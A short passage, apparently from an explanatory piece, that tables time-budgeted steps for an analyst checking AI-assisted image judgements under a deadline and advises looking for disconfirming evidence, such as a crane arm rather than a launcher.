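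| Step | Ten minutes | Two hours | Evidence that it helps under a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record an answer and a confidence level | 1 min | 5 min | Tested with timers, on logic puzzles |
| Open the software's label, early or late | 1 min | 5 min | Tested with a chatbot, on essays written in 10 or 30 minutes |
| Write down what would count against the answer | 1 min | 10 min | Inference |
| Look for it in a source other than the software | 5 min | 35 min | Inference |
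| Fill in a matrix and add base rates | – | 20 min | Inference; ACH did not improve accuracy in the test with UK analysts |
| Get a separate judgement from a colleague | – | 15 min | Inference from decisions that people had already made |
| Report the AI's part, the checks and the gaps | 2 min | 30 min | Inference |

With more time for the report, the colleague can compare each claim with its source, and the analyst can state on the first page which claims came from AI. The report on the Chinese ship apparently had no such statement.

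If she has only one hour instead of two, she should drop the matrix first, since it has the weakest test results and she can compare two hypotheses without it. She should still search for a crane arm even if the software, the chatbot and her colleague all say "launcher", because all three may have misread the photograph in the same way.
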